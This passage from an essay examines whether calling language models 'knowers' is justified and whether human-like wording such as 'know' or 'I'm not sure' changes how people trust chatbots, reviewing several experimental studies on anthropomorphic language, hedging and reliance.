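The critics' general point is sound. Suppose a shopkeeper notices that customers usually underestimate their bills by about a pound. He can predict their guesses by adding up the exact prices and subtracting a pound. The customers may be rounding every price down, but the shopkeeper doesn't round anything. His predictions are accurate because he has learned what their method produces, and he doesn't need to know what the method is.

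As with the Bayesian models of everyday predictions, many mechanisms could produce the same choices. Van Rooij and colleagues add that any finite set of observations fits infinitely many accounts of *what* the person is computing, since the accounts can differ on unobserved cases.

The choice of experiments matters too. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Francis and colleagues, in which people made very different moral judgements about a runaway trolley in virtual reality than when they read about it. A model that predicted only the readers' judgements might have learned how people respond to written stories rather than how they would act in the situation.

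Successful predictions show that a model has captured regularities in what people do, and they can rule out theories that predict different behaviour. In the argument from computation in people, they can support the claim that a model and a person produce similar results on certain tasks, but they give much less support to the claim that the two produce those results in a similar way.

### Evidence for the missing premise

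We need a theory of what the relevant computation is before we look for evidence that a machine performs it. One theory might be that someone who knows where a shop is stores a single record of its location and uses it to answer many questions. A rival theory might be that she stores a separate answer to each question.

To test these theories on a person, we could tell her that the shop has moved across the river, then ask how she would get there, whether she would pass the station and how long the walk would take. All her answers should change together if she uses a single record, but if she stores separate answers, some should stay the same until someone corrects each one.

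We can ask a language model the same questions. We can also change its internal state directly, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced "France" with "China". The swaps did not always work, so they only partly support the idea of a single record. People might not pass perfectly either, since someone who can tell you the shop's new address may still walk to the old one out of habit.

Shared failures could be better evidence of a shared process than shared correct answers, as with Marr and Poggio's algorithms for seeing depth. But language models learn from what people write, and may copy human mistakes through a different process. This is especially likely if developers train a model on people's choices, because those choices include the mistakes. Researchers would therefore have to look for shared errors in new kinds of task, where the model could not have learned which errors people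 make.

Studying a network's internal states may also be harder than it looks. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* uses complexity theory to examine the popular belief that being able to observe and alter everything in a network gives researchers a shortcut to theories of cognition. If the difficulties it discusses concern the hardest cases, researchers could still discover how a particular network answers a particular kind of question. ImageNet shows that a problem that is intractable in general can be manageable in the cases people care about.

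Cappelen and Dever think that examining a network's mechanisms can't help us discover a model's mental states. They can therefore ascribe knowledge to a chatbot without waiting for experiments on its mechanisms, but they also can't use favourable results to answer someone who suspects that the chatbot is an elaborate lookup table.

Goddu and colleagues think that only something with tasks of its own can know anything, so even a close match between the person and the model would not satisfy them. A computationalist can ask whether having a task of one's own is itself a matter of computation. If it is, researchers can look for it in a machine. If it isn't, and knowing requires it, then human knowing is not just computation, and the argument from people to machines fails whatever researchers find in machines.

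## Whether the shared vocabulary misleads people

Goddu and colleagues call it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit language models with even some human-like knowledge. Philosophical arguments bear mostly on whether it is misguided. Whether it is dangerous depends partly on whether words such as "know" lead people to make mistakes. Researchers can test this by changing the words and observing what people do.

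Suppose a pharmacy's leaflet says that its chatbot "knows" about thousands of medicines. A customer asks whether she can take two of them together, and the chatbot replies "I'm sure that's safe", followed by three fluent paragraphs about the liver. If she wrongly believes it, she may have trusted the leaflet's description, the chatbot's "I'm sure" or the fluency of the explanation. People who object to saying that machines know things are mainly complaining about wording like the leaflet's. Rewriting the leaflet would not change the chatbot's answers, which could still mislead customers.

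### Changing only the description

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested descriptions of AI on 815 people in the United States. Participants answered similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

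The survey questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The human-like wording had little or no immediate effect on the answers. A separate group read articles warning of catastrophe from AI, and their views did change, so the survey could detect the effect of a single reading session.

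This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect on people's general opinions. It is weaker evidence about the pharmacy's customer, because nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to believe a particular answer. Most participants had presumably heard human-like language about AI for years, and a few pages of plainer prose may not undo its influence. Hou and colleagues leave open whether repeated exposure has an effect.

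An earlier experiment asked about trust more directly. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of fictional products, such as two online tutors, and asked which they would trust. Each pair had one human-like description and one plain one. When choosing for themselves, people picked the human-like description 51 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from half. Emily Bender, a prominent critic of human-like language about AI, was one of the researchers.

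The researchers also looked separately at descriptions that used words such as "know", "believe" and "decide". People choosing for themselves preferred these descriptions 56.5 per cent of the time in the first study, but 49.8 per cent in the second. The words described recommendation systems and personal assistants in the first study, and tutors and shopping apps in the second. People still leaned towards human-like descriptions of the recommendation systems and assistants in the second study, which described them with words about agency instead. The type of product therefore seems to explain the preference better than words such as "know" do. The experiment's main weakness is that the products were imaginary, and people might have behaved differently with real ones.

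Changing more than the wording can have a larger effect. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In a study of 470 people, those who watched the companion video rated the models higher on mental capacities such as having intentions and remembering things. A second study, with 604 people, found the same, and also found that people who watched the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

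But each video also had its own section: the machine video explained how a model generates text, while the companion video described models as possible social partners. Viewers of the machine video could therefore learn a fact about how models work as well as hear a different vocabulary. The results show that people's beliefs about language models can change after five minutes of video, but not that changing a single verb would have the same effect.

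Wording may matter more for blame. Freire and colleagues cite a finding by Petersen and Almor that framing AI systems as agents or as instruments affects how people divide responsibility for harm between a system and its creators. Hou and colleagues found no substantial effect when they asked people to rank the user, the developer and the system. Both findings could be right if people pay more attention to a description of the system that caused the harm than to general articles they read beforehand.

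### When a chatbot says how sure it is

Phrases such as "I'm not sure" could mislead people by making a chatbot sound like a person with doubts. They could also help by warning people not to rely on it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. Some of these participants saw a version that began half its answers with a hedge, worded either in the first person or impersonally.

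| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Half with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |

The first-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and made people more accurate. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant, but the experiment does not show that the two kinds of hedge differ in their effect on accuracy. Participants did not rate the search engine as more human-like when it used the word "I".

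The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. People who saw first-person hedges did about equally well on the hedged and unhedged answers, which suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general. They were also less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such phrases.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a similar pattern with a wider range of phrases. People relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, and on answers beginning "I am certain it's" 96 per cent of the time. They also relied heavily on answers that expressed no degree of certainty, and human raters tended to mark down text that expressed doubt. Training a chatbot on such ratings may teach it to leave out the hedges that would have helped its users.

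Kim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that comes close to isolating the effect of the word "know". A system called ShapeBot gave recommendations with phrases such as "ShapeBot thinks" or "ShapeBot knows", and the choice of phrase affected how much people relied on it. However, "knows" also expresses more confidence than "thinks". If a friend tells you that Anna *knows* the shop is shut, you are less likely to check than if Anna only *thinks* so, even though you believe Anna has a mind in both cases. ShapeBot's users may have responded to the same difference in confidence.

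### Long explanations

People can misjudge an answer even when nobody has described the system to them and the answer contains no phrase like "I'm sure". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The participants saw each question and the model's explanation, but not the probabilities the model had assigned to its answers.

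In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher confidence only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to trust, but their explanations did not convey it well.

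In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations that varied in length and expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the expressed confidence matched the model's probability, people were better at judging the answers.

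The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are now old, so the size of the gap may be different today. Length is also only one part of fluency. Still, people in these experiments overestimated a system from its answers alone, and plainer language in the news would not prevent that. Suitable hedges in the answers might prevent it, even though a hedge such as "I'm not sure" is itself human-like wording.

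### Which risks have evidence behind them

Freire and colleagues list 21 risks of treating AI systems as human-like, in five groups:

- *epistemic* risks, which concern what people believe and whom they trust;
- *affective* risks, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot;
- risks to *human agency*, such as losing skills by delegating too much;
- *normative* risks, such as blaming a system instead of the company that deployed it;
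- *societal and institutional* risks, such as political manipulation and weaker oversight.

The epistemic risks are the most relevant to the word "know". One is that people will trust a system too much because they overestimate its abilities. Freire and colleagues cite a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. People who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to take it. These are correlations, so good advice in the past may have led people to think that ChatGPT knows things, rather than that belief leading them to take its advice.

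In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 270 Reddit users who saw an AI assistant built into the site. People who thought the assistant was intelligent tended to trust it more. Once the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, seeing the assistant as human-like was no longer reliably associated with trust in its ability, though it was still associated with thinking it benevolent. If people respond to competence, replacing "the system knows medicine" with "the system answers medical questions reliably" might not change how much they trust it.

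Another epistemic risk is *cognitive surrender*, accepting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and letting it override your own judgement. In an experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and let them consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Bad advice made people less accurate than those who had no assistant, and consulting the assistant made people more confident even when it led them to the wrong answer. But Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues caused this, as Freire and colleagues acknowledge. People might surrender in the same way to a tool without such cues, such as a calculator.

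The case for a third risk, the *illusion of understanding*, rests on argument. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett worry that scientists will mistake better predictions or more papers for better understanding. Freire and colleagues add that saying an AI system "discovers" or "understands" things may make this worse, because such language hides the human choices behind the system. This is plausible, but a scientist could make the same mistake with a statistical model that nobody describes in human terms.

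Experts may also be misled by their own vocabulary, as McDermott feared. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling a model's intermediate text its "reasoning" has led researchers to overestimate models and pursue doubtful projects. Someone could test this by giving researchers the same results, described with and without the word, and asking them to predict how the model would do on a new task.

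### Mistakes in the other direction

Mechanical language could mislead people too. If a hospital tells a nurse that a system "only predicts the next word", she may ignore a correct warning about a patient's allergy. To show that the wording causes such mistakes, researchers would have to find that people reject more *correct* answers after reading it.

The experiments above give only indirect evidence of this. Chen and colleagues' machine video made people more wary of inconsistent answers, which is usually sensible, though an answer can be right even if its explanation contradicts itself. The video did not reduce the mental capacities people attributed to the models. In Inie and colleagues' first study, people choosing for themselves preferred plain descriptions of drones to human-like ones, so human-like wording can also reduce trust.

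Whether caution helps also depends on how reliable the system is. Kim and colleagues' search engine was wrong half the time, so people had a lot to gain by doubting it. Suppose a system is right on 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, and its users reject ten of its answers at random. They will usually reject nine or ten correct answers and avoid at most one mistake. With a mostly reliable system, the same hedges, or a description of the system as mere autocomplete, might therefore make people less accurate.

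Freire and colleagues also worry about the effect on how people see themselves. They cite Burgess's argument that interfaces which lead users to attribute intelligence to a machine can also lead them to misjudge their own abilities and contribution, which he calls "self-dehumanization". For example, a student might say that a chatbot wrote her essay, although she supplied the argument and corrected its errors. Freire and colleagues offer no experiment showing that this happens or that human-like wording causes it.

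Describing memory as storage and retrieval does not imply that people have no judgement or feelings, so a computationalist can answer the charge that her theory denies them. But her words could still affect how listeners treat people. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a nurse "forgot" a dose and others that the nurse "failed to retrieve the instruction", then comparing how much sympathy each group felt for the nurse. If the second description made people less sympathetic, the computationalist would have a reason to choose her words carefully, but the result would not be evidence against her theory.

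### Misleading words and false ones

A machine's statement can be inaccurate without misleading people. Kim and colleagues added "I'm not sure" to answers at random, so the phrase did not reflect any uncertainty in the system, yet it helped people avoid mistakes. A true statement can also mislead. For example, patients who are truthfully told that a clinic's doctor has 30 years' experience may trust her too much on a new treatment she has never studied.

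Experiments can show what people expect when they hear that a chatbot "knows" a drug's dose, and whether the chatbot meets those expectations, but they can't test Goddu and colleagues' claim that knowing requires having tasks of one's own.

Someone who rejects that claim could accept that "know" misleads people and still think that some machines know things. She might then keep the word and say more about what the machine gets wrong, just as the clinic could tell patients which treatments its doctor has not studied.
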